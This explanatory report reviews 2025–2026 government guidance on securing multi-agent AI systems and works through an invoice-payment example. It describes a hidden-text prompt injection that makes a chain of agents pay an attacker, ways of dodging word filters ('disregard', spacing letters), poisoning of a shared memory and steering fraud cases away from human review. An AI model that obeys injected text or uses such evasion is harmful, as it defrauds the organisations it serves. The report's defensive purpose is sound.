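# National cybersecurity agency guidance on systems of several AI agents, 2025 to 2026

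## Systems of several AI agents and the bodies that advise on securing them

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, connected to tools and memory so that it can plan and act as well as answer questions. For example, a language model alone can draft a reply to a question about an unpaid invoice, but an agent can also open the invoice, look up the contract and start the payment. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and exchange messages or results.

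Since 2025, government bodies have published advice on securing AI agents, and some of it covers systems in which agents pass work to one another. These systems raise problems that a single agent does not, and an organisation that wants to build or buy such a system needs to know which of those problems the official advice covers.

### One task and three agents

Take a company that pays its suppliers with the help of three agents. An employee in the accounts department types a request: check the March invoice from a parts supplier against the contract, and pay it if the two agree. The request reaches an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. *Securing Agentic AI*, a 2025 discussion paper from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the general pattern in similar terms: each agent can handle subtasks and coordinate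 with the others through an orchestration layer. The work then goes like this:

1. The orchestrator asks an invoice reader to compare the two documents. This agent can open email attachments and the contract archive. It cannot move money.
2. The invoice reader compares prices and quantities and sends back a short result: the amounts agree, 18,400 euros are due, and here is the account number.
3. The orchestrator sends the amount and the account number to a payment agent, with the instruction to pay. The payment agent can edit supplier records and release bank transfers. It has no access to email or to the contract archive.
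4. The payment agent makes the transfer and returns a confirmation number. The orchestrator reports back to the employee.

Delegation means that one agent hands a task, and sometimes permissions, to another. In the example, the orchestrator does this twice. An inter-agent message is anything one agent sends another, whether an instruction, a result or data. The example contains four. A person can easily tell that "pay this" and "the amounts agree" are different kinds of message, but a language model receives both as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates what the model should carry out from what it should only take into account.

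The company has also applied least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. One agent reads outside documents and another makes payments, and neither can do both.

Some agents create other agents in the middle of a job, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the other "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain) point out in their joint guidance of May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The operator may then not have a complete list of the agents at work.

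If one team writes all three agents, they can pass text to each other in any form. Agents from different makers need a common format, and two open protocols now supply most of the vocabulary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), connects agents to tools and data. The payment agent might use it to reach the bank's software. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets agents find, instruct and answer one another. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* likewise assigns tools to MCP and communication between agents to A2A.

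*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how an A2A exchange works. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The orchestrator reads the card and sends a message. It usually gets back a task with an identification number, follows that task through states such as working, completed or failed, and collects the output at the end. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the orchestrator. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

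Messages that cross a network also need protection. When a browser opens a bank's website, encryption hides the traffic and a certificate proves that the site is the bank's, but the browser usually doesn't prove its own identity. Mutual TLS is an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a certificate, so the payment agent can reject any program that lacks the orchestrator's certificate. Such checks have to be turned on. Ghumare's guide includes a sample server that runs on the developer's own machine and accepts requests without authentication.

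### What a second agent changes

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. This can happen with only one agent. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. With a lone agent, the damage depends on what that agent can reach. If the company ran only the invoice reader, an attacker who planted instructions in an invoice might get a false report out of it, or perhaps the contents of a contract, but not a payment, because the invoice reader cannot make one.

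With the invoice reader back in the chain, the attacker sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that its record should be updated and the payment sent to a new account. The invoice reader reads this line with the rest of the page and reports that the amounts agree and that the supplier has new bank details. The orchestrator turns that report into an instruction to update the record and then pay. The payment agent receives this as an ordinary instruction from its usual source and sends 18,400 euros to the attacker.

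The white text began as data in an invoice. The orchestrator received it as a finding, then the payment agent received it as an order, and neither message showed where it came from. The payment agent cannot check the invoice because least privilege denies it access. A filter that scans the agent's incoming messages for suspicious commands would probably miss the order, because it is a polite, well-formed sentence about bank details.

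The attack also crosses a permission boundary, since the attacker could influence only an agent without access to money but still got money moved. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few privileges manipulates a program with more into doing what they could not do directly. Trust between agents makes such attacks worse. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an attacker who takes over one agent can also harm every agent that trusts it unconditionally.

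Two of the standard defences would not help here. Mutual TLS would correctly confirm that the orchestrator sent the instruction. A review of each agent's permissions would find nothing wrong, because each agent has only the permissions its own task requires and the weakness lies in the combination of agents. Better defences would apply at the hand-over. For example, the payment software could require a person to confirm any new account number, or text from outside documents could carry a label that stays attached as it moves along the chain.

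A chain of agents can also go wrong without an attacker. If the invoice reader misreads 1,840 euros as 18,400, the later agents will treat the wrong figure as correct.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries and controls at the handoffs. A single agent that could both read email and release transfers would not be a safer choice, because one injected line could make it go wrong and there would be no handoff at which to catch the problem. Splitting such an agent in two can close a route to the money, but only if something checks what passes between the two new agents. Adding a payment agent to a system that only reads invoices opens a new route.

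### Who writes the advice, and what force it has

Most of the documents are voluntary guidance, which carries no penalty for anyone who ignores it. Cybersecurity agencies write much of it. The main ones are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain, the Australian Signals Directorate, and the Cyber Security Agency in Singapore. Regulators can also write voluntary guidance. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates information technology and media, launched a framework for agentic AI that the law firm blog Inside Privacy describes as non-binding.

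A control catalogue lists measures that lower security risks, such as permission checks and logs, so that an organisation can select the ones it needs and an auditor can go through them. Standards institutes such as NIST in the United States write catalogues, and so do private bodies such as the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation that publishes the CIS Controls. Digitalisation World's *Extending CIS controls to AI, Agent, and MCP environments* describes companion guides that apply the CIS Controls to language models, agents and MCP. The MCP guide covers, among other things, the management of "non-human identities", which are accounts that belong to software rather than people. Following a catalogue is voluntary unless a contract or a government requires it.

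Legislatures pass laws, regulators or courts enforce them, and they bind everyone within their scope. They usually apply whether or not they mention AI agents. For example, data protection law covers the personal details in a supplier's file whether a clerk or software opens it.

Industry consortia and vendors make up the rest. OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes lists of threats, and so does the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry consortium that shares its initials with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Vendors explain how to secure their own products. Protocol specifications also contain security rules, which bind only developers who want to conform. The Model Context Protocol specification, for instance, requires that users explicitly consent to all data access and operations. This rule is clear for one person with one agent. In the invoice example, however,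 the employee agreed to a payment on a condition, and two hand-overs separate that agreement from the payment agent's call to the bank's software, so it is not obvious what the employee has consented to.

Government guidance from 2023 and 2024 covered models, not cooperating agents. The UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which CISA (2023) announced with 23 organisations as co-signatories, comes closest to covering agents, in a line on restricting the actions that AI components can trigger. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) focuses on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the interfaces to them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) have the stated aim of addressing both classical risks, such as supply chain attacks, and attacks on machine learning.

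Singapore's cybersecurity agency released an addendum on securing AI agents in October 2025. Its press release, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025), explains that agents bring new risks because they have new capabilities and access to tools and data. The Five Eyes countries followed in May 2026 with their first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

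### Six questions and four degrees of specificity

Because these documents differ so much, a common set of questions and a scale make it easier to judge each one. Both are this report's own, and no agency has endorsed them. The questions are based on the ways the invoice example can go wrong.

1. How does an agent know who the other is? The payment agent should act on the orchestrator's instructions and refuse an impostor's. Certificates, keys and registers of approved agents belong under this heading.
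2. Whose authority does a delegated task carry? Suppose the employee may approve invoices up to 10,000 euros and the payment agent can release any sum. Either the employee's limit travels with the task, or delegation has just given the employee a power that the company withheld.
3. What checks the content of a message? This is where the poisoned invoice gets through. A system can have a perfect answer on identity and still pay the attacker.
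4. What stops a failure from spreading? Once the invoice reader is compromised, every later invoice is suspect. Someone must be able to cut it off without halting all payments, and to find out which results other agents have already used.
5. Can an investigator reconstruct a decision across agents? The invoice reader's log shows a document and the payment agent's log shows an instruction. Unless a shared task number or something similar ties them together, nobody can show that the one led to the other.
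6. What if the other agent belongs to another organisation? The A2A Project's own illustration has a repair shop's mechanic agent asking a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The shop cannot set that agent's permissions, and under A2A it does not see the agent's tools or plan. Any answer that relies on controlling both ends fails at this point.

The scale measures how specific a piece of advice is. The advice may name just a risk, or it may give a control against the risk, a mechanism that carries out the control, or a test that a system can fail. The May 2026 guidance contains all four for identity, which makes the differences easy to see.

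| Degree | What the advice names | Example from the Five Eyes guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A risk | An attacker who steals an agent's keys can pose as that agent |
| 2 | A control | Use identity-based boundaries to keep agents to authorised actions |
| 3 | A mechanism | Authenticate all calls between agents with mutual TLS |
| 4 | A test | Deny access to any agent or key that is not in the trusted registry |

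The last row is a test because it specifies the required outcome. A tester can present an unlisted key, and the system passes only if it refuses the key. "Identity-based boundaries" can't be tested this way, because the developer of nearly any system with user accounts could claim to have them. Protocol specifications also contain testable rules. In A2A, according to Ghumare, a program that receives a notice about a task must check that it created that task, so a tester can test the rule by sending a notice with an invented task number.

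Advice of a higher degree is not always better, because a precise test of something trivial protects very little and precise advice goes out of date faster. Ghumare, who wrote an early comparison of A2A and MCP in 2025, now judges that almost everything in that year's guides, including his own, is wrong at the level of individual data fields. An agency that had prescribed those fields in 2025 would have had to revise its guidance by March 2026, when version 1.0 of A2A became final. This is a fair reason to keep protocol details out of government guidance, but a much weaker reason to stop at naming a risk, because a rule such as "refuse unlisted keys" holds under any version of any protocol.

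## Singapore's Cyber Security Agency: controls between agents

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its advice on agents as an addendum to guidelines it had issued in 2024. The Addendum shares its main title, *Securing Agentic AI*, with the discussion paper that the agency and FAR.AI released two days after the Addendum's draft. The Addendum lists controls that an organisation can adopt, while the discussion paper surveys open problems and explains why conventional security controls are necessary but not sufficient for agents.

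Several of these controls apply to traffic between agents, and the discussion paper's judgement describes them well. The permission controls are conventional and precise enough to test. The controls on message content are weaker, and the poisoned invoice causes harm through that content.

### From draft to final text

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released the draft on 22 October 2025, during Singapore International Cyber Week, and took comments until the end of December. Version 1.0 followed on 17 June 2026, a few weeks after the Five Eyes guidance. The agency worked on it with industry, government and international partners, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

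The controls are voluntary, and "system owners" can choose the ones that suit their systems. In the invoice example, the system owner is the company that runs the three agents. The controls cover only cybersecurity. Wider questions, such as who in the company is responsible for a wrong payment, belong more to the framework that IMDA launched in January 2026. The agency intends readers to use the Addendum together with the Guidelines and the Companion Guide, both from 2024. Those two documents apply to any AI system, with general principles in the Guidelines and practical measures in the Companion Guide.

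The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore submitted ten numbered points on 30 December. Its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) welcomes the draft's statement that implementation is voluntary, which is still the case in the final version. The chamber mainly asked for more detail. It wanted to know what counts as "adequate" human oversight when a decision cannot be reversed, how people can oversee agents that decide so quickly, and how a company should carry out taint tracing (following untrusted data through a workflow) without building expensive new systems. It also suggested referring to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and using data classification or an existing trust framework to define trust boundaries.

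Only one of the chamber's ten points concerns the links between agents. It mentions the value of "including" the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol, which the chamber regards as complements to MCP and A2A. The chamber could be praising the draft for covering these protocols or asking the agency to add them. The table of threats to communication between agents in the final text deals with A2A. The chamber does not dispute the controls on messages, permissions or delegation, although these include the most debatable advice in the document.

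In the final text, the control on communication between agents recommends cryptographic authentication of messages "if needed". A company that cannot tell which oversight is "adequate", the term the chamber asked about, will also have trouble deciding when it needs this authentication.

*Request for Comment Response* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, proposes a baseline subset of the controls with an "enhanced" tier above it. This would have helped a small company with three agents and one security engineer, which cannot do everything at once. The multi-agent controls also differ a lot in cost. A permission check takes a fraction of a second of ordinary computing, while a vote among several agents multiplies the bill for running the models.

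### Chains, swarms and shared failures

The Addendum compares multi-agent systems with single agents and describes design patterns that range from sequential to swarm. In a sequential system, each agent finishes its part and passes the result to the next. In a swarm, the agents decide among themselves how to pass work around, so the order isn't set beforehand. The invoice system has an orchestrator in the middle, but it is close to the sequential end because the order of the work never changes.

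The choice of pattern determines how many routes between agents need securing. Counting each direction separately, ten agents that each hand work to the next in a row have nine routes. If one of the ten is an orchestrator that exchanges messages with each of the others, there are 18. In a swarm where every agent can write to every other, there are 90.

The way agents are connected also determines where an error can spread. In a sequence, a misread amount affects only the later agents, so an investigator knows where to look. In a swarm, the error can return to its source. The invoice reader might wrongly report that a supplier has changed banks, a second agent might repeat this to a third, and the third might pass it back to the invoice reader, which would then seem to have independent confirmation of its own mistake.

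The Addendum also covers correlated failures, in which several agents in a system fail together because of a shared cause. Shared causes are common because many companies run all their agents on the same language model, and the agents often read the same documents and use the same tools. If an update makes the model worse at reading tables, every agent that reads tables gets worse at once. Using several agents to catch mistakes therefore helps less when they tend to make the same ones.

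### The controls and how specific they are

The table lists the Addendum's controls that concern several agents, along with each control's grade on the four-degree scale and the problem it addresses.

| Control | Measure | Degree | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Check permissions on every request to each agent | 4 (test) | Authority |
| 2.7 | No delegation between agents outside predefined workflows | 4 (test) | Authority |
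| 3.1 | A cap on interactions per task | 3 (mechanism) | Spread of failures |
| 3.4 | Authentication between agents | 2 (control) | Identity |
| 3.4 | Cryptographic message authentication "if needed" | 3 (mechanism) | Identity |
| 3.4 | Task segmentation | 2 (control) | Authority |
| 3.4 | Consensus for critical decisions | 2 (control) | Content |
| 4.1 and 4.2 | Message sanitising, such as removing the word "ignore" | 3 (mechanism) | Content |
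| 4.1 and 4.2 | Checkpoints | 2 (control) | Content |
| 4.3 | Circuit breakers | 3 (mechanism) | Spread of failures |
| 4.3 | Tracing | 3 (mechanism) | Reconstruction |

### Permissions and delegation

Under control 2.6, the system checks permissions on every request to each agent. Checking only once, when two agents first connect, would take less work, but withdrawing a permission during a job would then have no effect until the connection closed. Suppose the company discovers that an attacker has taken over the orchestrator, and withdraws the orchestrator's right to order payments. The payment agent would refuse the next order under control 2.6, but would keep carrying out orders if permissions were checked only at the start. A tester can reproduce this by withdrawing a permission halfway through a task, which is why the control reaches degree 4.

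The check does not stop the poisoned invoice, because the orchestrator has permission to order payments. It also does not specify whose permission counts. To enforce the employee's limit of 10,000 euros, the payment agent must check the employee's rights as well as the orchestrator's. The request must therefore include the employee's identity in a form that the orchestrator cannot alter.

Control 2.7 allows agents to delegate to each other only in predefined workflows. In the invoice system, the orchestrator may give tasks to the other two agents, but the invoice reader may not delegate. If a line hidden in an invoice causes the invoice reader to send an order directly to the payment agent, the payment agent rejects it. This is also easy to test by sending such an order from the invoice reader's account. The control does not stop the white-text attack, because that attack uses only the approved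 route.

The rule suits a sequence better than a swarm. Agents in a swarm decide during the work who should take over, so there is no workflow to write down. A company could instead list which agents may delegate to which others. But a list of all 90 routes in a ten-agent swarm would forbid nothing, and a list of only a few would stop the agents from choosing freely who takes over. Agents that create other agents cause a similar difficulty, since a new agent cannot be on a list written before it existed. The owner would have to write the rule for types of agent, for example that no agent created during a job may order a payment. A company that applies control 2.7 strictly therefore has a reason not to use a swarm for work that involves money, even though the Addendum includes swarms among its patterns.

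Task segmentation, part of control 3.4, means dividing a task so that no single agent holds all of it. The company in the example has already done this by separating reading from paying, but it is not obvious how finely to divide. Its payment agent can both edit supplier records and release transfers, so a single false order is enough to change a supplier's account number and send money to the new account. Accountants have long given these two jobs to different people. The company's system would arguably pass "Segment tasks", a rule of degree 2, but it would fail a rule of degree 4 such as "No agent may both change an account number and pay into it".

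### Proof of who sent a message

Control 3.4 also covers authentication between agents. The Five Eyes agencies are more specific and name mutual TLS. The Addendum gives the owner more freedom, which may be sensible for a document that has to fit many kinds of system. But a password shared by all three agents would count as authentication of a sort, and it would let any one of them pose as another.

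Cryptographic message authentication is a separate step. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and attaches the code to it. The recipient, who has the same key, repeats the computation. If anyone has changed even one digit of an account number on the way, the codes differ and the recipient rejects the message. In a variant, the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An investigator can then show which agent's key signed an order. This cannot be shown with a shared key because both sides have it.

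Whether a system needs a code on each message depends on the path the message takes. Mutual TLS protects one connection, so if the orchestrator connects directly to the payment agent, nobody can change the order on the way and the code adds little. Larger systems often send messages through a queue, a program that stores them until the recipient is ready. Mutual TLS then protects the connections on either side of the queue but not the order stored in it, which an administrator or an intruder could edit. The code would reveal the edit but not a repeat, so an intruder could submit a genuine payment order twice unless each order also had a number that the payment agent accepts only once.

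"If needed" is therefore defensible as engineering, but it doesn't help readers decide when to use the control, and the conditions are simple to state. Agents need message authentication wherever a message passes through software that neither the sender nor the recipient controls, and wherever someone may later have to prove who sent it. With these conditions, a reviewer could check the control by drawing the path of each message and looking for unprotected stops.

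Neither mutual TLS nor a code on each message would stop the white-text attack, because the genuine orchestrator sends the order to pay the attacker.

### Limits, breakers and traces

Agents can get stuck sending each other messages. An invoice reader might ask the orchestrator which contract to use, the orchestrator might ask for more detail, and the exchange could continue for hours while the company pays for every message. An attacker could also start such an exchange on purpose. Control 3.1 caps the number of interactions per task. A legitimate payment in the example takes four messages, so a cap of twelve would leave room for a few questions.

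For the cap to work, the owner has to decide what counts as one task. An agent that delegates often opens a new task with its own number, and if the count restarts for each one, the total number of messages allowed grows with the number of tasks. If a task opens five subtasks and each of those opens five more, there are 31 tasks, which at twelve messages each can exchange 372 messages without breaking any limit. Subtasks should instead count toward the original request's cap. Even a well-designed cap catches only long exchanges, so it would miss the white-text attack, which takes four messages, the same number as a legitimate payment.

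The circuit breakers in control 4.3 are a software version of the ones in a house. A breaker counts failed calls from one program to another. After a set number, say five within a minute, it blocks further calls, waits, and then lets one through as a trial. This keeps a broken agent from tying up the agents that depend on it. A breaker can also isolate the invoice reader while clerks check invoices by hand and payments continue.

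A breaker that counts error messages would not react to the poisoned invoice, because the invoice reader answers promptly, the order is well formed, and the transfer succeeds. To react to this attack, the breaker would have to count events closer to the harm, such as changes of bank details. If the company normally sees two of these changes a month, three in one afternoon could stop all payments to new accounts until a person has checked the changes. The first transfers may have gone out by then, so the breaker would limit the damage from a series of poisoned invoices but do little against a single one.

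The other half of control 4.3 is tracing, which links the logs of different agents. The orchestrator gives the employee's request a number, and each agent logs this number with every message it sends or receives, along with which earlier message led to it. An investigator who starts with the bank's confirmation number can then work back to the invoice with the white text. Once the company knows that the invoice reader was misled on 3 March, it can also use these records to find every later payment that relied on the invoice reader's results.

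Tracing is probably the most useful of the multi-agent controls for its cost, and a company can test it by choosing a past payment at random and asking a colleague to find the source document. The log shows that the orchestrator received the report about new bank details and then issued the order, but not whether the sentence about bank details caused the order. Ordinary software does not have this limit, which arises because a language model takes in everything it has received at once. The cause will usually be obvious in a short chain, but it may not be when each agent has received dozens of documents.

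### Removing words from messages

Controls 4.1 and 4.2 cover message sanitising and checkpoints. Sanitising means cleaning a message before the next agent reads it, and one form in the Addendum is removing words such as "ignore". The idea comes from a well-known style of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden text to make the model ignore its previous instructions.

The main argument against this is in Annex B of the same document, which acknowledges that prompt injection has no deterministic solution, meaning no fixed rule that is certain to stop it. A list of forbidden words is a fixed rule, and the white text in the invoice would pass it because it contains no suspicious word. Attackers who do want to cancel earlier instructions can write "disregard" or "the above no longer applies", use another language, or put a space between the letters. A language model can process all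 of these, but the filter recognises only what is on its list.

The filter also damages legitimate messages. A supplier might write, "Ignore our invoice of 3 March, which contained an error." Without the word "ignore", the instruction is lost, and the company may pay both the original invoice and the corrected one. "Do not ignore the early-payment discount" becomes "Do not the early-payment discount", and the model would have to guess the missing verb.

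Sanitising can undo another of the Addendum's controls, which a developer who adopts the controls one at a time could easily miss. If the sender attaches a cryptographic code and a filter then removes a word, the code no longer matches and the recipient rejects the message. If the filter runs before the sender computes the code, an attacker who controls the sender can switch the filter off. To avoid both problems, the recipient can check the code, store the original for investigators, and then clean a copy.

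The filter may be worth having as one layer among several, even if there is "no deterministic solution", because a word list takes almost no effort to add and stops the simplest attacks. This argument is stronger for a filter that flags messages than for one that deletes words. If the filter flags the supplier's message for a person to read, a false alarm wastes a minute. Deletion changes the meaning of the message, and the next agent gets no sign that anything is missing.

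A stricter kind of sanitising would restrict the form of the message. The company could let the invoice reader return only the invoice number, the amount, and whether the amount agrees with the contract. The orchestrator's software would discard anything else, and the payment agent would take the account number from the supplier's record, so the news about the bank could not reach the payment agent. This is also a fixed rule, but it works without having to recognise an attack. Injected text could still make the invoice reader report a false amount or falsely confirm that the amount agrees with the contract. The method suits only narrow jobs, because agents that summarise reports or write software for one another have to exchange free text.

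The checkpoints are more promising than the word list. A checkpoint before payment could compare the account number with the one on record and, if they differ, hold the transfer until an employee has telephoned the supplier. The employee has to use the telephone number already on record, since the poisoned invoice may contain a new one. This would stop the white-text attack without having to judge whether any wording is suspicious. But a checkpoint at which a second agent checks whether the orchestrator's order looks reasonable would let the payment through. Because the protection depends on what the checkpoint compares, "checkpoints" alone remains at degree 2.

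### Agreement among agents

For critical decisions, control 3.4 recommends consensus, so that no agent can decide alone. Suppose the company replaces its invoice reader with three, and pays only if at least two of them approve. If each wrongly approves 5% of bad invoices and their mistakes are independent, at least two will approve the same bad invoice about 0.7% of the time. This cuts the error rate to about a seventh, but running three readers costs three times as much.

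The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful given the Addendum's own account of correlated failures. Three copies of the same model reading the same invoice can be misled by mostly the same things. If 4 of the 5 percentage points of error come from a cause that misleads all three copies at once, such as an unusual layout, the majority will be wrong in just over 4% of cases, and the company will gain almost nothing from paying for two extra agents. Requiring all three to agree does not help much either, because the shared failures still get through.

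These figures apply to accidental mistakes. The risk from an attacker is higher, because an attacker can test different wordings on the same model until one works, and only then send the invoice. A text that reliably misleads one copy is likely to mislead the other two.

Consensus voting could reduce random errors even when all the voters are copies of the same model. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. If one of three copies misreads 1,840 as 18,400, the other two may well read it correctly, and the vote corrects the error.

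Voting protects against manipulation only if the voters have different information and work differently. One agent could read the invoice while another, on a different model, sees only the contract and the supplier's payment history. The second agent never reads the white text hidden in the invoice, so the attacker cannot use it to give that agent instructions. If the second agent reports that the supplier has used one account for six years, the disagreement gives an employee a reason to check. Often the second voter can be a few lines of ordinary software that compare two account numbers, because hidden text cannot change the result.

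To be testable, the control would have to define a critical decision and state how many voters take part, how many must agree, and what the voters may not have in common. The last condition matters most because, without it, a company can run one model three times on the same document and truthfully report that it uses consensus.

### Threats to A2A and the limits of attestation

Annex C contains a table of threats to A2A. A threat on its own is degree 1 on the scale, but naming the protocol makes the table easier to use. Developers who use A2A know the few places where one agent depends on what another has sent (the agent card, the message, the notices about a task's progress, and the output), so they don't have to work out where a general warning such as "agents may be impersonated" applies. However, the table will become outdated as the protocol changes, and version 1.0 became final only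 three months before the Addendum did.

A digital signature on an agent card can prove who published the card, but not that the agent does what the card says. In the A2A Project's example of the repair shop and the parts supplier, an attacker could publish a card in the supplier's name that directs orders to the attacker's own server. Checking the signature would expose this, provided that the shop already knows the supplier's genuine key.

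For ordinary programs, attestation can partly close that gap. A chip in the computer calculates a fingerprint of the software the computer has loaded and signs the result, so that someone elsewhere can verify which program is running. The Addendum acknowledges in an annex that cryptographic attestation for language models does not exist. The repair shop therefore cannot verify which model answers its questions, or whether the supplier has replaced it with a cheaper one.

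Even if attestation worked for agents, it would prove less than it does for ordinary software. A fingerprint of the model's weights would show that the supplier is using the model it promised. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and whatever it has just read, so an agent that has been reliable can later follow an injected instruction even though the model's fingerprint has not changed. Inside one company, the owner can compensate by restricting what each agent may do and tracing what it did. The repair shop cannot do this with the supplier's agent. It can limit what it accepts from that agent, for example by refusing any change of bank details that arrives this way, but otherwise has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

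## Singapore's Cyber Security Agency: two multi-agent systems assessed

The Addendum, *Securing Agentic AI*, lists controls and sets out a method for assessing risk, so that a company can work out which controls its own system needs. It applies the method to example systems, two of which have several agents: Onboarder, which a bank uses to take on new clients, and ScamSeer, which detects fraud.

According to the discussion paper from the agency and FAR.AI, few frameworks give security teams comprehensive step-by-step instructions. The two worked examples help fill that gap, but their risk scores are based on assumptions, and neither risk table covers a false message from one agent to another.

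### From a diagram to a risk score

The method has six steps. For the invoice system, they would work like this:

1. Map the workflow. The company draws its three agents, the tools and data that each can reach, and the routes between them.
2. Assign an autonomy level from 0 to 3, which describes how freely the language models decide what happens next.
3. Trace untrusted data. The company starts from each source that an outsider can influence, such as an emailed invoice, and follows the data to every agent and tool it can reach. This is taint tracing.
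4. Score the impact and likelihood of each threat, and combine the two scores into a risk rating.
5. Choose controls against the threats.
6. Score the threats again with the controls in place, to see how much risk remains.

Two engineers examining the same system should draw roughly the same map and find the same routes for untrusted data, but they could easily disagree about how likely an attack is or how much a control reduces that likelihood. The first three steps are therefore the more reliable part of the method, and a company would benefit from them even if it never filled in a score.

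### Four levels of autonomy

The levels come from *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which NVIDIA published in February 2025. They classify systems by what determines the path from a request to a result.

| Level | What happens after a request | Can an engineer list every path in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One call to one model | Yes, there is only one |
| 1 | Several calls in a fixed order | Yes, there is only one |
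| 2 | A model chooses between paths at fixed decision points, without loops | Yes, but nobody knows which path a request will take until it runs |
| 3 | A model freely decides which tools or other models to call, and can revise its plan | Generally not, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps |

The invoice system belongs at level 2. Its agents always work in the same order, as at level 1, but the payment depends on whether a model finds that the invoice and the contract agree, and at level 1 no model's answer may affect the path. If the orchestrator may also decide on its own to call the invoice reader again or try another plan, the system is at level 3, even if this rarely happens. The company can keep the system at level 2 with ordinary software that permits only listed paths, which is roughly what the Addendum's rule on predefined workflows requires.

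NVIDIA points out that most of the risk lies in tools that can do something sensitive, such as complete a purchase or send an email, so a higher level does not in itself mean a higher risk. A level 1 system that can release bank transfers might do more harm than a level 3 agent that can only summarise public news. The level mainly indicates how hard it is to work out where untrusted data can go. This is useful to know before buying an agent, and the discussion paper advises companies to require vendors to disclose the level.

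### Following untrusted data

An engineer can do taint tracing on a diagram, before anyone builds the system, by marking everything downstream of an untrusted source. Software can also do it while the system runs. NVIDIA describes software that marks a workflow run once untrusted data enters it, and from then on either blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again.

In the white-text attack, the mark would pass from the invoice to the invoice reader's report, then to the orchestrator's order to the payment agent. The payment software would then hold the transfer, whatever the wording of the invoice. But genuine invoices also come from outside, so under the same rule the software would hold every payment.

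A practical rule has to be narrower. The company could let marked data determine the amount, up to a limit, but never the account number. The software must then mark individual pieces of data instead of whole runs. This is easy as long as ordinary programs handle the data, because if one program copies an account number from a supplier's record, another can check where the number came from. But if a language model writes the account number into a sentence, anything the model has read could have influenced that sentence, so the software has to mark all of it.

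Marking data in a running system also depends on good records. CrowdStrike told the agency that taint tracing needs "rich, timely and well-governed telemetry", meaning the data that programs send out about their own activity. It suggested that the agency recommend a single data layer to bring these records together. CrowdStrike sells such products, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. The technical point is still sound, because if one program fails to pass on the mark, untrusted data looks clean to every program after it. Tracing data on a diagram doesn't require these records, so even a small company can do it.

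### Onboarder: a line of agents with a shared memory

Before opening an account, a bank has to establish who the client is, and often where the client's money comes from. Onboarder divides this work among several agents. The Addendum places the system at level 1 because its workflow is linear, with each agent passing its result to the next. The agents also draw on data sources and share a memory.

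One row of the risk table covers prompt injection through a poisoned database. An attacker who can edit a record in a database that Onboarder consults could add a sentence stating that the bank's compliance staff have already approved the applicant. An agent that reads the record might report this approval as a fact, and the later agents would probably accept it. The Addendum rates the threat's impact as "Severe" and its likelihood as "Possible", which makes the risk medium-high. With controls in place, the impact is still "Severe", but the likelihood falls to "Rare" and the risk to low.

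Taint tracing should work well here because a linear system always uses the same sources in the same order, so an engineer can see which agents come after the poisoned database. For level 1, NVIDIA suggests tracing the data by hand and ordering the steps so that untrusted data never reaches a sensitive tool. For example, if one of Onboarder's agents needed to change a client's record, the bank could put that step before any agent opened outside documents.

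However, if every agent can read and write the shared memory, each can influence all the others, as in a swarm. The system would still be at level 1, since the level depends only on the order of the calls.

A memory that lasts from one client to the next would create a loop. The last agent might save a note about one client, and the first agent might read it while working on another. If the note contained an injected instruction, the attack would reach clients unconnected to the attacker. The engineer would miss this by tracing only a single application from left to right. The bank can prevent it by giving each application its own memory and deleting that memory at the end. A tester can easily check for the loop by putting an unusual word in one client's file and seeing whether it turns up in another's.

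### ScamSeer: a workflow that branches

ScamSeer is at level 2 because its workflow branches. A system with three decision points and two options at each has at most eight paths, and an engineer can trace untrusted data along all eight. NVIDIA recommends finding the paths where this data reaches a sensitive tool, then removing those paths or cleaning the data. If neither is possible, a person should approve the action.

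A branch also gives an attacker a new target. For example, a fraud detection system might send some cases to a human investigator and close others automatically. A scammer who can't persuade the system that a payment is safe might still get the case onto the path without human review. The next agent might receive only a case number, with none of the scammer's text. Taint tracing that follows only text would treat this agent as clean, even though the scammer influenced which agent got the case. An engineer should therefore mark a decision as untrusted whenever untrusted data could have influenced it.

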